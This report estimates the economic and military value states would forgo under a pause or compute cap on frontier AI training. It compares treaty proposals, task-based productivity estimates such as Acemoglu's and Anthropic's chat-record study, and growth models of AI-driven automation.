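# What States Would Forgo by Restraining Frontier AI: Economic and Military Estimates

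## What states would give up under a pause or cap on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work of building more capable ones. Developers train these systems by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Only a few companies do this at the largest scale, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for limits on this work because they fear that AI will advance faster than people's ability to control it. Some heads of those companies have recently done the same. Restraint here means any agreed limit on the work, whether a pause, a cap or a slower pace.

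New AI systems may raise economic output and strengthen armed forces, and a state that holds its developers back gives up some of both benefits. Estimates of how much it would lose differ by orders of magnitude, partly because economists disagree about AI and partly because many of the figures measure different things.

### Three proposals

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want states to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty centered on a compute cap, which limits the number of operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) that a developer may use to train one model. Training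 above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted.

That cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, exceeded it fourfold, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models for safe purposes, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, the treaty would also restrict research into them. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility, so the rule would affect far more than the largest AI companies. The halt would last until the safety problem is solved, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on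 industry and financial markets.

Plan A is looser. It is the main recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by a group of forecasters in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. Chips move into data centres that each side can inspect, and companies go on training and selling models there. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. They stop around 2035, when the best models match the most gifted humans, and start again in 2040. In its July 2026 announcement, the AI Futures Project put superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, so the plan delays it by ten years. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading over perhaps a decade what would otherwise happen in one year.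 Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so whoever was ahead in 2029 would lose that lead.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for less. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".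 By December he had softened a little, saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that it would last (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

### Forgone value

The cost of any of these schemes to a state is its forgone value: what the state would have gained without restraint, minus what it gains under it. That is a gap between two paths. Write *Y*free(*t*) for a country's output in year *t* with no agreement, and *Y*restraint(*t*) for its output in the same year under one. Then

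forgone value in year *t* = *Y*free(*t*) − *Y*restraint(*t*)

and the total cost is the sum over all the years that the agreement affects, usually with distant years counting for less. The same subtraction works for military power, except that power has no unit as handy as the dollar.

The economy would keep changing with or without restraint. Under restraint, firms would go on finding uses for the models they have, and a country could grow faster than it ever has and still forgo a great deal. In the extreme case, Plan A, Astral Codex Ten expects double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth during the slowdown itself. That would be an enormous boom compared with 2026, but estimating the forgone value also requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown with no deal.

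Forgone value is also a gross figure. It is measured against a future in which AI delivers what its developers hope for, so it leaves out the accidents, wars or loss of control that restraint might prevent. A government would have to weigh those harms separately, because preventing them is the reason for restraint.

### Five distinctions behind the estimates

A good part of AI's future economic value may not require new frontier models. A hospital that starts using a 2026 model in 2029 gains from adoption, the spread of AI use through firms and public bodies, and a compute cap would not reduce that gain. Training dependence is the share of AI's future economic value that requires new frontier training rather than the spread and refinement of existing models. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would add $1 trillion to a country's yearly output by some date and that training dependence is 30%.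 A total halt to frontier training would then cost $300 billion in that year, and attributing the full $1 trillion to the halt would overstate its cost by more than a factor of three.

The share will probably change over time. In the first year of a halt, firms would still have a long backlog of uses for the models they already own. After twenty years, more of what they lacked would be models that nobody had trained. The share also depends on the terms of the halt. The treaty of Scher and colleagues blocks both large training runs and algorithm research, the two routes to better models, so a state would forgo nearly everything that depends on further training. Plan A allows training up to the level of top human ability, so states would mainly have to wait until 2040 for capabilities above that level.

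Whether the value is delayed or lost matters just as much. Amodei hopes for a year or two of delay, Plan A imposes ten, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty has no end date. A state that postpones a gain still receives it, and economists can estimate the cost of waiting. But some losses during a delay are permanent. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An open-ended halt is harder to classify because its length depends on research that nobody can schedule. A government that expects to leave office long before the halt ends may count the value as lost.

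Economists also separate a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate, and news reports often blur the two. "AI will double the economy in 15 years" sounds like a claim about a level. To turn it into a growth rate, find the yearly factor that gives 2 when multiplied by itself 15 times:

2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047

So doubling in 15 years takes growth of about 4.7% a year, which falls inside the 4–5% that Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. In a country that would have grown at 2% anyway, AI's contribution is 2.7 percentage points, a percentage point being the unit for a change in a rate. Compare that with a one-time gain of 10% that arrives at once and leaves growth at 2%:

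| Output, starting from 100 | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no gain from AI | 135 | 181 |
| 2% growth plus a one-time 10% rise | 148 | 199 |
| 4.7% growth | 200 | 400 |

The one-time rise leaves the country 10% richer than it would have been after both 15 and 30 years, while faster growth leaves it about 50% richer after 15 years and more than twice as rich after 30. Two studies could therefore give similar estimates of AI's effect in the first few years but very different estimates of the cost of a long halt. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of estimate, with GDP rising by 8% by 2030 in one scenario and growth reaching 15% a year in another.

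The effect of a delay also depends on whether AI raises output once or makes it grow faster. If a country delays the one-time rise by ten years, it loses a tenth of its baseline output in each of those years and nothing afterwards. If it delays the faster growth by ten years, its output stays about 23% below the unrestrained path for as long as both paths then grow at 4.7%. Only a burst of extra growth after the restart would close the gap. Plan A more or less assumes this, with AI capability taking off soon after 2040.

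All these sums concern absolute gains, which benefit a state regardless of what other states do. A cancer cure helps French patients just as much if Chinese patients have it too. A relative gain matters only because a rival lacks it, and much military power is of this kind. Economic growth can bring both kinds of gain. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows at 150% a year and the Chinese economy at 100%. The ratio of American to Chinese output therefore rises by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year. If the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times larger after ten years. China would still be in danger, even though its own output had grown a thousandfold. Plan A would address this danger by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

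Amodei fears both absolute and relative losses, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These losses have to be estimated differently. If every state forgoes the same proportion of its output, each has a large absolute loss but no relative loss. A treaty that erases one state's lead causes that state a relative loss, which world GDP does not measure, and benefits its rival.

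What a state gives up therefore depends heavily on who else stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A state that stops alone gives up its position almost at once, but its economic loss might be smaller than it looks, because its firms could buy or copy better models built abroad if foreign developers let them. If every state stops, none falls behind by stopping, but there are no better models to buy or copy, so a universal pause can reduce a country's output more than a solitary pause would, while harming its security much less. An estimate of "the cost of a pause" is ambiguous unless it specifies which other states pause.

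### The cost a government believes in

A government cannot know before signing a treaty how much it would forgo, and it cannot check afterwards because it never sees what would have happened without the restraints. Its decision therefore depends on what ministers and their advisers believe it would give up. If the governments concerned think a treaty ruinous, it will fail even if they would in fact lose little. A government that underestimates AI might instead sign away a great deal, then want to withdraw once it learned AI's value.

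Several things distort estimates of what states would give up. Moll and Imas point out that many of the highest growth forecasts come from inside the AI industry. People in the industry know the technology better than any finance ministry does, but they also profit when others expect a lot from it, though that doesn't prove their forecasts wrong. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei puts the money to be made from AI at trillions of dollars a year and calls it "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain.

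Some losses from restraint are easier to see than others. If technology shares fell on the day an agreement was signed, the fall would be public within hours, and the companies affected would know which officials to complain to. If restraint prevented a drug from being invented in 2038, no shareholders would be there to object. Benefits that survive restraint, such as the slow adoption of existing models by hospitals and tax offices, are hardly more visible. A government that judged by what it could see might overrate the losses of a few large firms and miss most of the effect on everyone else, whether harmful or beneficial.

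Events in Washington in September 2026 give some idea of how one leading state weighed the matter. In mid-September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. On 29 September President Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House and offered terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of those measures in itself limits how large a model a company may train. A government would choose such terms if it thought it would lose a great deal through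 restraint or if it thought the danger small, and we cannot tell from the accord alone which belief carried more weight.

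## Productivity estimates built up from tasks

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from single tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint or fixing a software bug. Economists estimate how many tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings across the economy. This method has produced the lowest figures in the debate. But the figures mostly measure the value of existing models, which a cap on training would leave in use, so they don't show that restraint would cost little.

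### Acemoglu's sum

The usual template comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. When one activity becomes slightly more efficient, TFP in the whole economy rises by the size of that improvement times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy gains 0.2%. For AI, this becomes

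TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break each term in two, which leaves four numbers to estimate:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

A task is exposed if AI could greatly speed it up. Eloundou and colleagues had rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, and from their ratings Acemoglu put the exposed share at 19.9% of GDP. Not every exposed task is worth handing over, because the software has to cost less than the labour it saves. Here he borrowed a figure of 23% from a study by Svanberg and colleagues. Two experiments, one with customer-service staff and one with professionals writing documents, gave an average labour saving of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the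 cost of exposed tasks, so the saving in total cost is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%. Then

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy of about $30 trillion, it would add roughly $210 billion to annual output by the end of that period. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expected AI to save less on work that depends heavily on context. Allowing for that brought the ten-year total below 0.53%, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a survey of such estimates.

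The 23% is the weakest of the four inputs. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, or image recognition, rather than the language models that most forecasts are based on. Their figure also reflects the computing costs of the time, and Acemoglu in effect assumed those costs would stay the same for ten years.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel used the formula two months later and got an answer almost ten times as large. They raised the exposed share to 60%, taking it from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires rather than at its tasks. They raised the share worth automating to 50%, which is about where Svanberg's figure would arrive in ten years if computing costs kept falling by 22% a year. And they put the labour saving at 40% by including a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster, a trial that Acemoglu had set aside because its task was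 too narrow. Their sum is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

or 0.68 percentage points a year. With the lowest and highest inputs they considered defensible, the result ran from 0.07 to 1.24 points. As a check, they also asked what would happen if AI matched earlier technologies. A repeat of the American digital boom of the late 1990s would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and a repeat of European electrification in the 1920s would add 1.3.

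The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, mainly changed the exposed share. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses the same ratings as Acemoglu but puts the share at 40%, twice his figure. The estimates differ because Acemoglu and Arnon interpreted one score differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five classes by how much of the task AI could do, and gave the middle class, where AI could do 50–90%, a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the task, and left out the whole class. Arnon used the original definition, counted those tasks as exposed and gave them a weight of 70%.

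That change alone doubles Acemoglu's result to 1.4%. Arnon also assumes that adoption spreads over decades and that labour savings grow from 25% to 40% as the technology improves. The gain is 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks to less than 0.04, so almost all of the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output.

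In the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. They assume a 30% gain per task and apply all of it to TFP without multiplying by labour's share, on the grounds that workers who finish sooner also free up their computers and offices. They replace the share of tasks automated with the share of firms using AI, which they project from the spread of earlier technologies. Ten years after electricity became easy to use, 23% of American firms had it, compared with 40% for computers and the internet.

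The OECD paper then runs these gains through a model of the whole economy. Cheaper inputs help the firms that buy them, which raises the total gain. An effect economists call Baumol's disease lowers it. As AI makes some services cheap, spending shifts towards those it hardly improves, so sectors with slow productivity growth count for more in the average.

The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and brings in the others' figures step by step. It shows only the basic multiplication, not the later adjustments by Arnon and the OECD.

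| Inputs | Exposed | Automated | Saving in total cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| With Arnon's exposed share | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| With the OECD's saving | 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% |
| With the OECD's saving and adoption at the pace of the internet | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.4% |
| With Aghion and Bunel's exposed share | 60% | 23% | 15% | 2.1% |
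| With their share worth automating as well | 60% | 50% | 15% | 4.6% |
| With all their inputs | 60% | 50% | 23% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel changed three of Acemoglu's inputs, making each one and a half to three times as large. The gap between their estimates comes from multiplying these changes together. None of the changes is unreasonable, which is a reason to distrust the precision of any figure in the last column.

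Some of the better-known forecasts look higher partly because they measure labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, and the extra equipment raises output per hour again. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. A 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, quoted by Cunningham, was that AI would add just under 1.5 points a year to labour productivity for ten years and eventually raise annual world GDP by 7%. The bank assumed that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. The ten years begin only after AI has spread widely through business, which took about two decades with earlier technologies, so the forecast does not describe 2023 to 2033.

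### An estimate from chat records

For *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with its AI model, Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled person alone and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude estimated the time saved at about 80%. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of the American wage bill and assumed no gain from tasks that never appeared in the sample. It estimated that if the whole economy adopted current models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. TFP would grow by an extra 1.1 points a year, about fifteen times Acemoglu's figure.

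Most of that gap comes from the saving per task. If a task takes a fifth of the time, the worker is five times as productive at it, which growth accountants enter as a logarithm, ln 5 ≈ 1.6. If AI sped up tasks making up 11% of the wage bill that much, the total gain would be 0.11 × 1.6 ≈ 0.18, or 1.8 points a year for ten years. Anthropic's estimate could therefore be reached without AI affecting most of the economy, but only with savings far above those in controlled trials, which the company lists as 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and in some cases negative. One likely reason for the difference, which the company acknowledges, is that Claude cannot account for the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the chat ends.

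Another concern is that Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to estimate how useful Claude is. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software jobs with known durations. Their correlation with the true times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but it is weak evidence of how well Claude estimates times for legal or management work, where nobody has kept such records.

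Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) lowered the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Because Claude fails at many tasks, they multiplied each saving by its success rate, which reduced the 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chat service and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. They then allowed for bottlenecks, since the slow parts of a job limit the overall gain if they are hard to replace. A teacher who prepares lessons faster, for example, still has to teach the class. With both corrections, the gain fell to 0.6–0.8 points. If workers could instead shift their time towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the uncorrected 1.8 would rise to 2.2–2.6.

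According to a footnote in the same report, the estimate counts only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared 15 or more times would have raised it to roughly 5 points a year. The team chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8, so the agreement between the two studies does not confirm the estimate.

### Productivity measured so far

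The experiments behind all these estimates are old for this field. The supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) lists seven, all run between 2020 and 2023. The average gain is 37%, or 31% without the programming studies. These averages understate the effect because some trials measured time saved and others measured extra output. A worker who needs 40% less time can do 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 times as much, a gain of 67%. Converting time savings to output raises the average to 57%, or 41% without programming. A 2025 study of legal services found gains of 34% to 140%, according to *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026). But the researchers chose those tasks and observed people doing them.

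Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In 2024 about 9% of American firms used AI for anything, and only 4% used it in their core business of making goods or providing services. Adoption rose by about half over the following year. Filippucci and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which many firms were trying AI but few had got beyond pilot projects. They think gains may be small at first, while firms reorganise their work, and larger later.

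American labour productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. By Anthropic's figures, that equals the average since 1947 and is 0.3 points above the average since 2019. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is double the average since 2019, as Anthropic's original estimate would imply. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%.

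If AI caused the whole 0.3-point difference from the recent average, its effect would fall within the range of labour productivity gains in the lower forecasts, but nobody has shown that it did. The data cannot rule out the lower forecasts either, because the gains they predict for 2026 are tiny. Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, which is too little to detect in the national accounts. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year is not visible in the annual figure, but it assumes that universal adoption takes ten years and does not predict when the first large gains will come.

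### Products, research and better models

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu announces a study of AI's effect on the whole economy but then excludes the most important channels. This criticism applies to some degree to every estimate based on Hulten's theorem, because the theorem measures the gains from making existing tasks cheaper. It leaves out new drugs and services, which have no base-year cost for AI to reduce.

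Arnon acknowledges that his estimate omits new products and changes in quality. The omission need not bias the result downwards, since AI may also make some products worse. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people, will have negative social value. He is right that not everything new is a gain, but much of what people buy today did not exist a century ago, and a method that counted only the tasks of 1926 would have missed most of the growth since. The omission may be tolerable over ten years, but it is hard to defend over the decades that an open-ended halt could last.

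The estimates also leave out AI's effect on research, which is probably a larger omission. If AI helps scientists find ideas faster, productivity could keep growing faster after every firm has adopted the technology. Aghion and Bunel exclude this effect and say that their figure may therefore be a lower bound. They also give the sceptic's reply that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), whose work Cunningham summarises, include the effect. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a one-time gain of 18%. They then add one percentage point to the growth rate for faster innovation. Output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a 33% rise in the official projection they started from. The extra point is an assumption,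 though, and no task study could have shown whether it should be zero or five.

The estimates also rest on the abilities of older models. Anthropic's exercise holds AI's abilities fixed at their late-2025 level. The OECD's list of exposed tasks is based on language models from 2023, and even its more generous version only adds software built on top of them. Models have improved a lot since then. Appel and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed programming tasks of up to about two hours at least half the time. Opus 4.5, a more capable Claude model released within months of it, reached about five hours by the same measure.

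The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think that estimates leave out most of the gain if they assume models stop improving. A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. It gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries that Jones and Tonetti examined. Language models fit this argument imperfectly, because they arrived suddenly and the trials found large savings straight away. But if the argument holds even roughly, the value of automating a task depends heavily on how good the machine becomes later.

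Task-based estimates can allow for AI progress if their inputs do. Arnon has labour savings grow over time, and Aghion and Bunel include falling computing costs. But forecasters cannot derive future inputs from past experiments, so the more progress they build in, the more the result depends on their judgement. Hulten's theorem also holds exactly only for small changes, which makes it a poor guide when AI transforms a large part of the economy.

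### Rules on use and caps on training

Of the studies using this method, one from the International Monetary Fund comes closest to estimating what states would lose through restraint, although it examined regulation rather than a pause. Misch and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's inputs to Europe and got a productivity gain of about 1% over five years. According to the passages that Cunningham quotes, national occupational licensing rules, AI safety rules and data protection could together reduce that gain by over 30%, or about 0.3% of output after five years. That reduction depends on an assumption that the rules halve AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors they cover, and was not observed in European firms.

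The 30% figure should not be applied to a treaty on frontier training. A rule that stops a hospital from using AI to read scans immediately reduces the exposed share of GDP, however good the model is. A compute cap leaves that share unchanged but prevents new models from increasing it. A state could therefore gain the full 1% even under a strict cap, and Europe could lose a third of its gain without any cap in the world.

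The two kinds of limit partly overlap. If the monitoring in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty made existing models more expensive to run, fewer tasks would be worth automating, so the treaty would also reduce the gains from adoption.

Apart from that side effect, most of the value in the task-based estimates would remain under a cap. Anthropic assumed no better models, so all of its 1.8 points (or 0.6, after the corrections) would still have been available if every developer had stopped training in November 2025. The OECD's gains come from 2023 language models and the software around them. Aghion and Bunel's rise from 23% to 50% comes from cheaper computing, which a training cap would not directly prevent, although a ban on algorithm research might slow it.

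Only Arnon's projection allows a rough calculation of what a cap would forgo. If the labour saving stayed at 25% instead of growing to 40%, and everything else in the model stayed the same, the gain by 2075 would be about 25/40 of the projected 3.7%, or 2.3%, so the cap would forgo some 1.4% of output. By 2035 it would forgo less than 0.6%, even if the saving would otherwise have reached 40% by then. These losses are small for a treaty that could last decades because the model leaves out new products and faster research, the gains that depend most on training better AI.

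## Growth models in which AI automates most work

Growth models start from the whole economy rather than single tasks. An economist writes equations for how output depends on workers, machines and ideas, then works out what happens as AI takes over more of the work. These models can include effects that the task-based estimates leave out, most importantly faster research. Although the models share many equations, their results for the next ten or fifteen years range from growth barely above the usual 2% a year to growth without limit.

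### Why theory permits very fast growth

Rich countries grow slowly partly because they can't add workers as fast as they can build machines. A firm that doubles its computers without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output. In a textbook model where capital earns 40% of income, roughly the American figure, doubling all capital multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Each further doubling raises output by the same 32% but takes twice as much investment as the last, until new investment barely replaces what wears out.

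If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears. Doubling the machines doubles output, however many there already are, and

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

The result depends heavily on how much the machines cost and how fast they lose value. Korinek and colleagues use figures in which American capital before AI is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. If such an economy invested a quarter of its output, it would grow at 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year, which is not explosive. If the machines cost only as much as they produce in a year, the same investment gives growth of 0.25 − 0.05, or 20%. But if they are chips that lose a fifth of their value every year, growth falls to 5%.

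Moll and Imas doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth soon, but they accept this theory. They write that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits, and that a slightly extended undergraduate model will produce explosive growth from modest-looking numbers. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own.

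Research can also feed on itself. Most growth economists assume that new ideas come from research effort and get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* the amount of research, then

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, *R* grows slowly. If AI does it, and better technology means more or better AI researchers, *R* might rise in step with *A*. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(λ − β), so growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

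For the economy as a whole, Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and β at 2.86, based on measurements by Bloom and colleagues. A doubling of technology would then double the research but make further progress about seven times harder, so this loop alone would not produce explosive growth. Software may be different. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, sets out the conventional test in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*: if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, returns are high enough for an explosion once AI does the research. Epoch AI also argues that limits on working in parallel could delay the explosion. A thousand AI researchers cannot do a thousand years' work in one year if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

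### Tasks that hold back the rest

An AI system might design a bridge in a minute, but a crew still has to build it. When tasks complement each other in this way, output depends mostly on the slowest ones, and speeding up the others soon adds little. Economists call the slow tasks bottlenecks or weak links. The idea is related to Baumol's cost disease.

The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this effect is. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, a 10% fall in the relative price of a task raises its relative use by only about 5%, so its share of spending falls. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5, which makes bottlenecks tighter.

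A simplified economy shows how much they matter. Suppose people do all the work, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI then performs a share *s* of the tasks instantly and at no cost. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)². If none of them find other work, the factor is only 1/(1 − *s*). The table spreads each gain over 15 years. The 62% row uses the share of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

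| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output, if workers move | Extra growth a year | Output, if they do not | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 times | 4.9% | 1.4 times | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4 times | 9.7% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 62% | 6.9 times | 13.8% | 2.6 times | 6.7% |
| 90% | 100 times | 36% | 10 times | 16.6% |

If AI is confined to half the tasks, even infinite productivity at those tasks makes this economy only four times larger. After that, growth returns to normal unless AI takes over more tasks. Bottlenecks therefore limit how much a given amount of automation can enlarge an economy, but growth can be very fast before the economy reaches that limit. A fourfold rise within 15 years would be faster than anything a rich country has experienced.

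Aghion, Jones and Jones made the original argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They showed that an economy could keep growing at a steady rate, with capital's share of income well below 100%, even after machines took over nearly all production. Bottlenecks in research can prevent an explosion of ideas in the same way.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built their model for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research body. They divide the economy's work into tasks, and each task into single instances, such as reviewing one contract. Each instance goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. AI may help the worker or complete the instance alone. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, the 62% in the table above. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, often in unfamiliar occupations, so unemployment rises for a time.

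A scenario consists mainly of three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and the productivity gain per use. Two other settings determine how often AI replaces workers rather than helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people to do. The three scenarios start from roughly the same estimates for mid-2026.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
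|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Capital above the path without AI | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

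The totals in *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public presentation of the model, imply that American GDP in 2030 would be about $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion higher than without AI.

The productivity gain comes from much the same multiplication as Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, it is labour's share of income times the three numbers in the table:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14

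The 0.8 is the logarithm of a 2.2-fold gain. The exact solution is 13.4%, but GDP rises by 32% because automation makes machines more profitable and firms add a great deal of capital. The main version assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher instead of 32%. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, GDP would be 43% higher.

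Faster research contributes almost nothing in any scenario. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so an economy that is 32% larger spends 32% more on it. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, which makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been. The model also does not let new ideas improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues instead include any self-improvement in the gains per task that they assume at the start, and they think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

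They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and think that today's data cannot rule out any of them. They also do not allow for rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The 15% is therefore growth over a single year, and the model cannot be used to estimate how long it would last. Among the economists who commented on a draft, some thought the extreme case better suited to a thought experiment, others thought the modest case too low for what the data already show, and more than one argued that the model understates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

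### GATE and the research loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models more of the process that produces better AI, in three linked parts. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner, who cares about everyone's consumption now and in the future, decides how much to invest.

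Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, report in their commentary *AI and explosive growth redux* that its default settings give growth above 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating 50–70% of tasks. The 30% growth rate often associated with this line of work is that threshold, not a forecast for any particular year.

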